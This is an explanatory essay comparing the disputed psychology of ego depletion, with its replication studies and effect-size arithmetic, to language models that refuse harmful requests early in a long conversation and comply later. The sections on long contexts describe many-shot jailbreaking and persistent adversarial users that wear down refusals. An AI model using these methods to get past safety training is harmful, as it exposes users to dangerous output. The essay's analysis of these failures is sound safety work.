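# Willpower depletion in people and the weakening of AI safety behavior over long contexts

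## Self-control in people and refusal in language models

Ego depletion is a disputed effect in psychology in which using self-control on one task reduces self-control on a later, different task. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes show a decline that looks similar. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but some models that refuse at the start of a long conversation comply near its end.

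The common belief that self-control gets used up over the day is less certain than it was, according to Randles, Harlow and Inzlicht (2017) in *A pre-registered naturalistic observation of within domain mental fatigue and domain-general depletion*. They start with an example much like that of a person who concentrates on her work all day, chooses her lunch with care, stays polite to a trying colleague, and then spends the evening eating chips in front of the television. Many people would say that the day's restraint used up her self-control, and until recently many psychologists would have agreed.

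A chatbot may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply at the fiftieth turn because the user keeps asking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) warned of a similar failure in ChatGPT, which might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to address risk that emerges over the course of a conversation.

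A person's lapse in self-control and a chatbot's lapse in refusal may look alike but have different causes, and so need different remedies. If the person is short of something that rest restores, the remedy is rest. If the chatbot's lapse comes from the text that has built up in the conversation, a pause won't help, but deleting that text might.

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) uses the human term "cognitive fatigue" for the way a model's output deteriorates as it generates a long text. The term is convenient, but it does not explain the cause. The two opening cases are also less alike than they look, because the person gives in to something new after resisting other things, whereas the chatbot gives in to the same request it has been refusing.

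### How psychologists measure self-control

Self-control means overriding a strong impulse or habit in order to follow a goal or rule. Baumeister, Vohs and Tice (2007), in *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, describe it as the capacity to alter one's own responses, especially to bring them into line with ideals, morals and social expectations. Squeezing a handgrip for as long as possible counts because the person has to override the urge to let go, while holding a steady body temperature does not, since nobody does it deliberately. The concept is broad, and an experimenter who picks two tasks for a study is assuming that both require self-control.

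Everyday observation cannot show whether one act of self-control weakens the next. In *Too Depleted to Turn In*, Kamphorst, Nauts and colleagues (2018) asked 218 people which desires they had tried to resist the day before and whether they had gone to bed later than they intended. A link between the two could mean that resisting wore people down. Kamphorst and colleagues point out that it could also arise because tired people remember more resisting than they did, or because people feel after a hard day that they have earned another hour on the couch.

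Psychologists test for willpower depletion with a two-task design. They randomly assign people to a demanding or an easy first task, then give everyone the same second task. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike on average, so a difference on the second task that is too large to be chance must come from the first. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) used a version of this design in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Everyone first crosses out every letter "e" on a page. On a new page, some people keep this rule, while the others get a more complicated one and have to hold back the habit they have just formed. Everyone then works on geometric puzzles that have no solution, and the researchers measure self-control by how long each person persists.

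According to the resource model, self-control draws on a limited inner supply that runs down with use, so the first task should make people worse at the second. Baumeister and colleagues contrast this with the idea that self-control is a mental program that a person switches on. In that case, the first task should activate the program, and people should do better on the second.

A drop in performance on the second task would be evidence against the warm-up idea. It would not show that a supply had run down, because people who were bored or annoyed by the first task might also try less hard. Vohs and colleagues therefore asked participants how difficult, effortful and frustrating the first task had been, and whether they wanted to do well on the second. The outcome measure also has a weakness, because giving up on an impossible puzzle is arguably good judgment. The researchers excluded people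 who knew that the puzzles had no solution.

Other second tasks measure something closer to a single act of overriding. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes one in which three digits appear and the participant presses the key for the digit that differs from the other two. With 121, the answer is 2, which is in second place. With 112, the answer is still 2, but it is in third place, and the participant has to ignore its position.

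#### Effect size

Researchers compare results from puzzles, handgrips and digits by converting them to a common scale, the effect size d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. Suppose people persist with the puzzles for an average of 20 minutes after the easy first task and 18 minutes after the demanding one, and the standard deviation is 5 minutes. Then d = (20 − 18) / 5 = 0.4.

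With an effect of that size, the groups' scores overlap heavily. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the easy-task group will persist longer than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. With 25 people in each group, chance alone shifts the measured effect size (d) by up to about 0.55 in either direction in 95 of 100 repetitions, so a true effect of 0.4 could easily appear to be zero or very large. With 1,750 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.07.

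#### Preregistration and many laboratories

A large sample does not prevent bias from a researcher's choices about which participants to exclude, which measure to treat as the main one and which statistical model to fit. A researcher who makes these choices after looking at the data can try combinations until one produces an effect, often without realizing it. Preregistration means filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before the analysis begins.

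Randles and colleagues show how registration can work with existing data. They freely explored a first batch of records from students using an online study program, then filed a plan based on what they found. The company that runs the program gave them a second batch, from 8,754 students, only after they had filed the plan. The plan contained a coding error, which the published paper reports. Such errors are hard to hide once a plan is registered.

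In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams run the same procedure and pool their data to get a large sample and reduce the influence of any one team. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues recruited 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Specialists proposed tasks, and the participating laboratories judged which would work and be practical to run. Training videos and scripts kept the sessions consistent. Each laboratory sent its data to an independent handler, who disguised the outcome measures before passing the data to the analysts. The lead authors got access to the data only after the analysts had finished. Vohs, who led the project, had co-written the 2007 paper in favor of the resource model, so it mattered that somebody else ran the main tests.

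### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Llama 3 model's dictionary holds about 128,000 tokens. In that dictionary, "picture" is one token and "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic" (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*). Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its dictionary. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build the answer.

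The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers fixed by training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. The context is all the text the model is given when it produces its next word, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) formalizes the next token as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the recent tokens and on parameters that stay fixed after training.

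Attention is the part of the computation that combines information from different places in the context. For the current position, the model computes a score for each token up to that point. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. It carries forward a sum of information from those tokens, each weighted by its share. A model repeats this process many times across its layers.

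For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's share to 40 percent, even though its score hasn't changed, because the shares must add up to 100 percent.

Text in the context can also change what a model does in a more specific way. If a prompt lists several English words, each with its French translation, and ends with another English word, the model will usually continue with the French for that word, even without an instruction to translate. This is called in-context learning. The model picks up a pattern from examples in its context with no change to its weights, so the effect ends once the examples are gone from the context.

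### What safety training does

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires its command of language by learning to predict the next token over a huge body of text. Alignment training then adjusts the weights, often using human ratings, to make the model's answers helpful, honest and safe. Safety training, the part of alignment training that deals with harmful requests, raises the probability that the next tokens will form a refusal when the context contains such a request.

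A refusal is therefore text like any other, in which the model declines to supply what the user asked for. It can be partial. OpenAI's "safe completions" method trains a model to help as far as it can within safety limits, which may mean giving a general answer and leaving out dangerous detail. A product such as ChatGPT also has separate filters that block some answers after the model has written them. Those filters are not part of the model's own safety behavior, but a user who sees only the final screen may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter withheld the answer.

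Refusals are tricky to count. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of models that carry out tasks as agents, warns that something other than safety training may set off a refusal, and that a simple count mixes refusals made at the outset with those made after the work has begun. A person or program also has to judge each answer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) use a second model to label every reply safe or unsafe, and they acknowledge that another judge might label borderline replies differently.

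Chance alone can also produce what looks like a decline. A language model draws tokens at random, so it has some probability of refusing a given request. If it complies 2 percent of the time at every turn, the chance that it complies at least once in fifty independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. A chatbot that refuses at the first turn and complies at the fiftieth may therefore not have changed. The same arithmetic applies to a person who meets fifty temptations in a day. To show a real decline, researchers have to measure the refusal rate at each turn over many conversations, as Salmani and Lewis do.

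### Within a conversation, only the context changes

The results of safety training are stored in the model's weights, which do not change during a conversation. OpenAI's 2025 statement that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" is therefore misleading if taken literally. The model also keeps no separate record of the conversation. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) explains that the software appends each reply to the context, and the model works from that text the next time. A company can retrain a model between conversations, and a product may copy notes from old chats into a new one, but those notes are also part of the context.

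If a model becomes more likely to comply as a conversation goes on, the text of the conversation must explain the change. This holds even for the "fatigue" that Marwah and colleagues measure. Their index combines three signals: how little attention goes to the original prompt, how far the model's internal state has moved since the end of the prompt, and how far the model's uncertainty about the next token lies outside a normal range. All three depend on the model's weights and the preceding text, and none measures effort. Marwah and colleagues describe the principles behind the index as design requirements, not as a theory of why output gets worse.

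This makes models easier to experiment on than people. Conde and colleagues, who use models to rate how familiar words are, warn psychologists that earlier questions and answers in a chat will influence later ratings, and advise them to put each question in a fresh query when they need stable estimates. A fresh query removes the influence completely. An experimenter can also change a single reply in a transcript and run the same weights on both versions. Nobody can do that with a person, whose hunger, mood and hours awake change during the day.

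### Three meanings of "long context"

Reports that a model's safety behavior weakens in a "long context" can refer to three quite different situations.

In many-shot jailbreaking, someone fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. All of this can arrive in a single message, so the model need not have refused anything beforehand. The most obvious explanation for why this works is in-context learning.

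Some studies isolate the effect of length by adding padding that contains no examples of compliance and no pressure to comply. *When Refusals Fail* studies agents whose tasks come with large amounts of such padding. Marwah and colleagues run a similar test on ordinary question answering, varying the amount of neutral filler while holding the question and the evidence constant. If behavior changes under these conditions, the filler's content is an unlikely cause, and the way attention spreads over a longer text is a more likely one.

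The remaining situation is a long conversation with a persistent user. To study it, Salmani and Lewis have a second copy of the same model play a user who pursues one harmful goal throughout. Their longest conversations contain 51 replies from the assistant. They note that developers mostly do safety training on short, single prompts, so these conversations are very different from what the training covered.

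The evidence for each situation is separate, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others. Tests with padding, for example, tell us little about what happens when a user argues back. Long conversations are the hardest to interpret because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the assistant's own earlier replies all grow together, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone explains their results. The situations can also overlap. Once an assistant has complied with a persistent user, its context contains an example of compliance, like those in a many-shot prompt, that the user can build on.

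## The claim that self-control runs on a limited supply

Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice reported the founding experiments of the resource model in *Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?* (1998). They used the word "ego" in homage to Freud. As Baumeister and Vohs (2016) explain, Freud thought of the self as made partly of energy, an idea that had been almost absent from theories of the self for decades.

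According to the model, one supply serves every act of self-control, each act uses some of it up, and rest restores it. Muraven compares self-control to a muscle, which stays weak after lifting a heavy weight until the person rests. In the 1998 paper, deliberate choices also use up the supply, so the model covers more than resisting temptation.

Each part of the model leads to a different prediction. If all acts of self-control share one supply, then hiding your feelings during a sad film should make you worse at squeezing a handgrip afterwards, even though the two tasks have little else in common. If feelings and physical effort had separate supplies, hiding your feelings wouldn't affect the handgrip task. If use runs the supply down, a long first task should impair performance on the second more than a short one would. And if rest restores the supply, a long enough break between the tasks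 should remove the effect.

Nobody can say how much of the supply a person has or how much a given task uses, so a defender of the model can always explain a failed experiment by saying that the first task was too easy.

### Radishes and chocolate

In the best-known experiment, from 1998, 67 students skipped a meal and came to what they thought was a study of taste. The laboratory smelled of freshly baked chocolate chip cookies, and the table held a pile of them, some chocolates and a bowl of radishes. The experimenter told one group to eat only radishes and another to eat only the chocolate or cookies, then left each person alone with the food for about five minutes. A third group got no food and went straight to the second task. All the radish eaters obeyed, though a few picked up cookies to smell them.

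Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice, which was impossible. The radish group gave up after 8.35 minutes on average, the chocolate group after 18.90 and the no-food group after 20.86.

The no-food group shows that the radish eaters gave up on the puzzle sooner than normal, so the difference wasn't simply due to chocolate cheering the others up, but it doesn't show why. A hungry student given radishes next to fresh cookies may well be annoyed with the experimenter and see no reason to keep working on a tedious puzzle.

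The paper's other experiments used different tasks. People who chose to argue one side of an issue gave up on puzzles sooner than people who had no choice. People who hid their feelings during a film solved fewer anagrams afterwards. In the last experiment, when stopping a boring film meant pressing a button, people who had done a hard version of the letter-crossing task watched more of the film than people who had done an easy version.

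Depleted participants gave up early in one experiment and carried on longer in another. The 1998 paper explained the difference by proposing that depletion makes people passive, and that stopping the film took initiative. That may be right, but if both giving up and carrying on can count as signs of depletion, researchers need to say in advance which one they expect.

### The 2010 meta-analysis

By 2010 there were enough two-task experiments for a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (Hagger, Wood and colleagues, 2010) combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.62. With an effect of that size, a random person from the easy-task group will do better than a random person from the demanding-task group about 67% of the time. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis,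 2016) calls this a medium-sized effect and notes that the meta-analysis included only published studies.

The meta-analysis's table of tests, *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, lists the radish experiment at d = 1.79, which means a randomly chosen radish eater would give up before a randomly chosen chocolate eater about nine times in ten. In most of the tests, the two tasks came from different domains, such as controlling thoughts and then squeezing a handgrip. The effect still appeared, as would be expected if both tasks drew on a shared supply.

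The evidence that using self-control for longer weakens it more is much weaker. Tyler and Burns (2009) had people cross out letters for 3, 10 or 20 minutes before a handgrip test. The effect sizes in the table are 1.22, 2.60 and 0.44, so the longest task had the smallest effect. But each comparison had only two groups of ten people, and at that size chance alone can shift d by nearly 0.9 in either direction, so the experiment can't establish much about how the effect changes with the length of the task. Tyler and Burns (2008) tested recovery and found d = 1.56 when people had one minute between the tasks. People who had ten minutes did better.

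There is reason to distrust the average of 0.62, because the largest studies found much smaller effects. In the six largest, with 146 to 501 people, d ranges from 0.11 to 0.38, while the two smallest, with 16 people each, have values of 1.41 and 3.02. This pattern would be expected if small studies were published mainly when their results were striking. Later attempts to replicate the effect raised further doubts.

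The other reason is that many experiments varied a second factor, such as whether arguments were strong or weak, and depletion made a difference in only one condition. For several of these experiments, the table gives the effect from that condition. The average of 0.62 is therefore too high an estimate of the drop to expect after any demanding task.

### The glucose hypothesis

Researchers had no way to measure the supply except by the performance it was supposed to explain. In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and others proposed that the supply was glucose, the sugar that blood carries to the brain. They reported that blood glucose fell after acts of self-control, that people with lower levels did worse on the next task, and that a sugary drink restored their performance.

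The drink experiments were the most persuasive evidence for a limited supply. People did a demanding or an easy first task and then had a drink sweetened with either sugar or a sugar-free substitute. Hagger and colleagues' table includes two of these experiments. With the substitute, the demanding task led to more errors on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color (d = 0.73, 62 participants), and to more unsolved word puzzles (d = 0.46, 73 participants). With sugar, the drop in performance disappeared, as it would if self-control ran on a fuel that sugar replenished.

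The amounts of energy involved make this hard to believe. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so in a five-minute task it uses 6,000 joules, the energy in a little over a third of a gram of sugar. If self-control raised the brain's consumption by 10 percent, which is a generous estimate, the brain would use about 0.04 grams more. The blood holds four or five grams, and the liver replenishes it. Robert Kurzban made a similar objection in 2010.

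Experiments then undercut the glucose hypothesis. Daniel Molden and colleagues (2012) measured blood glucose more precisely and found no drop after self-control. They also found that people did better after rinsing their mouths with a sugar solution, without swallowing it. Simply Psychology's *Ego Depletion Theory* also says the glucose idea has not held up, because just tasting a sweet drink can restore performance. Sugar that never reaches the blood can't refuel the brain, so it probably acts as a signal, perhaps of reward, that makes people more willing to try.

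Strictly, this refutes only one candidate for the supply, but nobody has found a better one. Masicampo and Slepian (2016), in *Linking Diverse Resources to Action Control*, write more cautiously that control operates "as if relying on a limited resource." Baumeister and Vohs now hold that the brain starts conserving energy well before running out, which is a different theory from the 1998 one.

### Depletion and resistance to persuasion

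Most of the experiments so far use puzzles and handgrips. A smaller group of studies tests whether depleted people find it harder to say no to other people, which is closer to a user repeatedly pressing a chatbot.

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) reasoned in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation* that resisting an argument takes effort, because a person has to think of objections and apply them. Their 68 participants spent five minutes on a hard or easy letter-crossing task, then read either strong or weak arguments for a policy they disliked. Those who had done the hard task resisted less, mainly when the arguments were weak. Among participants who read weak arguments, those who had done the hard task wrote more favorable thoughts about the message than those who had done the easy one (d = 0.90).

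Burkley (2008) found nearly the opposite. The abstract, which the blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?* (2011) reprints, reports that depletion increased persuasion particularly when the arguments were strong. The four studies had 72, 22, 78 and 60 participants. The first tested whether resisting persuasion weakens later self-control. People who had read a persuasive message that affected them personally gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams than people whom the message didn't concern (d = 0.47). In the other three studies, the demanding task came before the message. Participants squeezed a handgrip in one study and spent five minutes trying not to think about a white bear in the other two.

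The resource model can explain either result. Depletion could keep people from noticing the flaws in a weak argument, or from making the extra effort needed to resist a strong one. Because the model fits both results, it didn't predict either, and the samples are small enough that the results could differ by chance.

Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009), in *Acts of Benevolence*, studied why people comply with requests, starting from the foot in the door, a sales technique in which a small request comes before a large one. They proposed that answering the small request depletes people, who then fall back on simple rules of thumb, such as returning a favor or staying consistent with what they have just done. People then comply with the large request if the rule favors saying yes.

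In the first of Fennis and colleagues' six experiments, with 39 students, one group answered 20 questions about their eating habits. The researchers then asked all the students to keep a food diary for two weeks. Of those who had answered the questions, 74% agreed, compared with 40% of the rest. The students who had answered the questions also produced fewer arguments against their own opinion in a later task (3.11 on average, compared with 4.15), which the researchers took as a sign of depletion. But the questions may also have made those students more interested in keeping a food diary.

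A later experiment avoided that problem by asking 37 students either hard or easy questions on the same subject, taxes. Students who got the hard questions were slower on the Stroop task and volunteered for an average of 2.28 future studies, compared with 0.95 for those who got the easy ones. Slower students also volunteered for more studies. That fits the proposal, but the experimenters randomly assigned only the questions, so some other effect of hard questions could have caused both the slowness and the volunteering.

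The fourth experiment is the most informative because it separates depletion from the rule of thumb. The 108 participants did a hard or easy letter-crossing task. The experimenter then did half of them a favor by excusing them from a dull mathematics test, and all of them were asked how much time they would volunteer as a research assistant. After the favor, the hard-task group offered 96 minutes and the easy-task group 42. Without the favor, both groups offered 43 minutes, so the hard task alone made no difference to how much time people offered.

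A field experiment with 100 students on a campus found a similar pattern. The students first traced figures for four minutes, and half of them, the depleted group, used their non-dominant hand while watching it in a mirror. The experimenter then complimented some of the students and asked everyone to take part in future studies. Among those who were complimented, 88.5% of the depleted group and 65.4% of the others agreed. Among those who weren't, 70.8% of the depleted group and 87.5% of the others agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, 80% of the depleted group agreed, compared with 76% of the others.

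Even on its supporters' evidence, depletion can help people refuse as well as make them comply. *Mindless resistance to persuasion* (2017) reports experiments in which people low in self-control resisted more when something in the situation, such as a disclaimer on an advertisement, suggested refusing. *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* (Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood, 2018) reports three studies, with 98, 104 and 137 people, in which depleted people agreed more with a persuasive message but were no more likely to change their behavior.

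In the studies by Wheeler, Burkley and Fennis, every first task with a stated length lasted five minutes or less. In one of Fennis and colleagues' follow-up studies, 46 people spent about two and a half minutes either answering questions about their health or giving directions to a stranger. Those who had answered questions then worked on an unsolvable puzzle for 62 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for those who had given directions (d = 1.18). That is a very large effect for such a short conversation, and if it were typical, most people would struggle to get through an ordinary morning. None of these studies shows what happens to a person who has to keep refusing for hours.

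### Depleted, tired, bored or persuaded

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist has spent her shift staying polite to angry callers. A doctor has asked her three times to release a drug without the required second signature, and she has refused each time. At the end of the shift he asks again, adding that the patient is getting worse and that the only other person who could sign has gone home, and she releases the drug.

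If ego depletion explains why the pharmacist gave in, the cause was the self-control used on angry callers, and a colleague who had worked the same hours with pleasant callers would not have given in. If the pharmacist was just tired, the colleague would have given in too, and both would be slower at jobs that require no self-control, such as counting tablets.

If she was bored, she was still able to refuse but no longer cared enough to, and she would have cared again as soon as her supervisor walked in. But recovering in this way doesn't clearly distinguish boredom from depletion. Hagger and colleagues found that incentives also improve the performance of depleted people, and a defender of the resource model can say that those people were drawing on a reserve.

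Or the doctor may have persuaded her. The patient's condition was new information, and she might have agreed at the start of the shift if he had mentioned it then. In that case her self-control didn't fail, and she may have made the right decision.

Persuasion is the easiest of these explanations to control for in an experiment, because researchers can give both groups the same message. If the depleted group agrees more, the quality of the argument can't be the whole reason.

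The easy version of the letter-crossing task is duller than the hard one, so boredom should, if anything, hurt the easy group more. The radish experiment gives no similar reason to discount boredom as an explanation.

Tiredness is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The radish eaters reported more of it than the chocolate eaters (d = 0.61), as did Wheeler and colleagues' depleted group (d = 0.44). Schmeichel (2007) had 61 people write for six minutes, some of them without using certain letters, and then repeat strings of digits. The restriction made people worse at repeating the digits backward (d = 0.51) but hardly affected repeating them forward (d = 0.08). The resource model predicts this, since reversing the digits takes more control. But reversing them is also harder, so a tired person would probably make mistakes there first.

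## What the replication attempts found

Asking whether the pharmacist was depleted or just tired only makes sense if depletion happens at all. Carter and McCullough (2014) report in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* that they had found the resource model useful in their theoretical work but couldn't produce the effect in their own two-task experiments. They turned to the 2010 meta-analysis to learn which tasks worked best and how many participants they needed, and came to doubt its average effect size (d) of 0.62.

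### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish some results than others. Suppose 100 teams run the same small experiment on an effect that doesn't exist. The usual threshold for statistical significance produces a false positive one time in twenty, so about five teams will find a significant difference, in one direction or the other. If only the teams with a difference in the expected direction publish, a later reader will find two or three successes and no failures.

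This kind of filtering could explain why the smallest studies in the meta-analysis reported much larger effects than the largest ones, because an effect has to be large to reach significance in a small study. Carter and McCullough tried to estimate how much of the 0.62 effect was due to this filtering.

Of the 198 tests, 151 were statistically significant. Even if the effect was as large as the studies reported, their average power (the chance of detecting an effect of that size) was between 55 and 63 percent, so only about 109 to 125 tests should have been significant.

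They then estimated what a study of unlimited size would find by fitting a line to the studies' effects and margins of error and extending it to a margin of zero. This gave an estimate of −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.02. A variant that uses the square of the error gave 0.25. In simulations, the first method does better when there is no real effect and the second when there is one. The standard rule is to use the second only if the first gives a result distinguishable from zero, so Carter and McCullough preferred −0.10. But the first method tends to underestimate real effects, so it could miss a modest one, and following the rule would then lead to the wrong estimate. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.25.

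The correction has worked well where it could be checked. American regulators hold records of 74 antidepressant trials, including some the manufacturers never published. The average effect was 0.31 across all the trials and 0.41 across the published ones. The correction gave 0.29 when applied to the published trials alone.

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay defending the effect, Baumeister objects that if the successes were luck, there would be just as many lucky findings in the opposite direction. That would be true if everybody published everything. But a researcher who expects depletion and finds that people did better after the demanding task will probably conclude that the experiment went wrong. Flexible analysis also pushes results toward what the researcher expects. Carter and McCullough cite a simulation in which the true effect was zero. Selective publication alone produced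 an average effect of 0.35, and adding flexible analysis raised it to 0.48.

Carter and others published a new meta-analysis in 2015 that included unpublished studies and had stricter rules about which experiments counted. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, the meta-analysis found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardized test. In *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* (2016), Michael Cunningham and Baumeister replied that it had discarded most of the relevant published work and relied heavily on unpublished studies from a small group of investigators. They added that its broadest analysis still gave an average effect of 0.43. The complaint about selection is reasonable, but 0.43 is the average before any correction for bias, so it doesn't address the main criticism.

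### How many people an experiment needs

For a two-group experiment to have 80% power, the number of people in each group must be about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard of significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because the formula squares d, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. An effect of 0.62 requires about 41 people per group, an effect of 0.33 about 144, and an effect of 0.06 about 4,400.

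The 198 early tests had 10,782 participants in total, an average of about 27 per group. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.62 about 60% of the time, an effect of 0.33 less than 25% of the time, and an effect of 0.06 about 6% of the time, which is barely above the false-positive rate.

With 27 people per group, an observed effect size has to be at least 0.55 to count as significant. If researchers published only significant results from studies of that size, the published average would exceed 0.55 even if the true effect were tiny. The early studies varied in size and some reported insignificant results, so this describes them only roughly, but their average of 0.62 is still weak evidence that the true effect is anywhere near that large.

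### The multi-laboratory studies

Small studies that failed to replicate depletion had begun to appear by 2014. *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control* reports four studies, two with community samples and two with young adults, that used popular tasks and found no depletion effect. But a small sample can miss a real effect or exaggerate one, so the much larger multi-laboratory studies are stronger evidence.

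#### Hagger and colleagues, 2016

Martin Hagger, the lead author of the 2010 meta-analysis, organized the first of these studies with Nikos Chatzisarantis. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) repeated a 2014 experiment by Chandra Sripada, Daniel Kessler and John Jonides in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. Participants pressed a button when a word on a screen contained the letter "e", but the depletion group had to not press it if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then did the task of finding the odd digit out.

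The effect size was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. According to Discover Magazine, 22 of the teams had predicted at least a small effect. Two laboratories found a significant effect, and a third found one in the reverse direction.

Critics blamed the first task for the failure to find an effect. Dang (2016) pointed out that the replication went straight to the complicated rule, so people had no habit to override. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) makes the same objection. It is a good objection, because self-control means overriding something. But the original 2014 experiment used much the same task and did find an effect. If the task can't deplete anyone, that effect needs another explanation, and the obvious one is chance.

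#### Dang and colleagues, 2021

Junhua Dang then led a replication with a different pair of tasks, which had produced an effect of 0.48 in a preregistered 2017 experiment. Participants in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) first did a Stroop task of 256 words. Three quarters of the words appeared in the wrong color for the depletion group, while the color always matched the word for the other group.

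The second task, the antisaccade task, measures whether people can stop themselves from looking at a sudden flash. A sign flashes on one side of the screen, and then a letter appears on the opposite side for a tenth of a second. Anyone who glances at the flash will probably miss the letter.

Twelve laboratories experienced in depletion research tested 1,775 people. The effect on errors was 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19. That is statistically significant, but a random person from the easy-task group would make fewer errors than a random person from the depletion group only about 53% of the time.

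Dang and colleagues asked each laboratory to test at least 140 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.48. If the effect had been that large, nine or ten of the twelve laboratories should have found it on their own. One did, and in five the depletion group made slightly fewer errors than the control group.

#### Vohs and colleagues, 2021

To address the objection about habits, Vohs and colleagues had everyone practice the simple letter-crossing rule for up to seven minutes, then gave some of them the harder rule for up to eight more. Twenty of the 36 laboratories used this task, followed by the unsolvable puzzles. In the other sixteen, people spent five minutes writing a story about a recent trip, and half of them could not use any word containing an "a" or an "n". These participants then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has, which are supposed to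 require controlled thinking because nobody knows the answer by heart.

The combined effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The analysts also found that the data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 estimates. This is evidence against an effect of 0.30 but is much weaker evidence about an effect of 0.10.

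The analysts excluded 30% of participants under rules fixed in advance, for example for making too many errors on the letter task or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and the two hypotheses fitted the data about equally well. Neither analysis suggests a large effect.

Participants' ratings of the first task help explain the later dispute. People in the depletion group found it far more difficult and effortful than the other group did (d = 1.64), but they were only slightly more tired afterwards (d = 0.24) and just as motivated to do well on the second task.

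The story task felt especially hard (d = 3.09 for effort, compared with 0.46 for letter crossing), yet it had no visible effect on the estimation questions (d = 0.01). After letter crossing, people gave up on the puzzles a little sooner (d = 0.15). If effort depleted people, the story task should have had the larger effect. Englert and Bertrams argue that the estimation questions don't measure self-control. Some depend on knowledge, such as how long it takes to iron a shirt, and answers score higher when they are closer to those of an earlier sample, whether or not they are correct. This criticism is fair, so the puzzles are the better test.

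The three studies used different tasks, so their average result is only a rough estimate. Weighted by precision, it is about 0.07, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.12. A few minutes of self-control may therefore have some effect on the next task, but an experiment would need thousands of people to detect it reliably. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (2018) analyzed data from Many Labs 3, another multi-laboratory project, and found no depletion effect.

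#### Dang and colleagues, 2025

Dang suspected that the first tasks had been too weak. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used the antisaccade task as the first task, for 30 to 40 minutes. The second was a go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to one signal and hold back for another. The 14 samples included 2,078 people in several countries, some in laboratories and some online.

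The effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, and the results varied between samples no more than expected by chance. With an effect size of 0.33, a random person from the comparison group would do better than a random depleted person about 59% of the time. These results are much stronger evidence than any of the early experiments provided.

| Study | First task | Second task | Laboratories | Participants | Effect size (d) |
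|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | Pressing a button for words with "e", with or without exceptions | Finding the odd digit out | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | Naming the ink color of 256 words | Antisaccade | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | Letter crossing (up to 15 minutes) or writing a story (5 minutes) | Unsolvable puzzles or estimation questions | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
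| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Antisaccade (30–40 minutes) | Go/no-go | 14 samples | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The longer first task is the most obvious explanation for the larger effect, but the studies also used different tasks. A direct test would randomly assign people to five, fifteen or forty minutes of the same task. Both tasks in the 2025 study involve holding back a quick response to something on a screen, so the result doesn't show that the effect carries over to very different tasks, such as squeezing a handgrip or turning down a cookie. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 2025 procedure yet.

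### Baumeister and Inzlicht on the 2025 result

Baumeister thinks the 2025 study should settle the matter. He argues that ego depletion is among the best-replicated findings in social psychology, with hundreds of significant results, some preregistered, from laboratories on several continents. He counts two complete successes and two partial ones among the multi-laboratory studies. He says researchers who found no effect had usually failed to deplete their participants, so they hadn't tested the theory.

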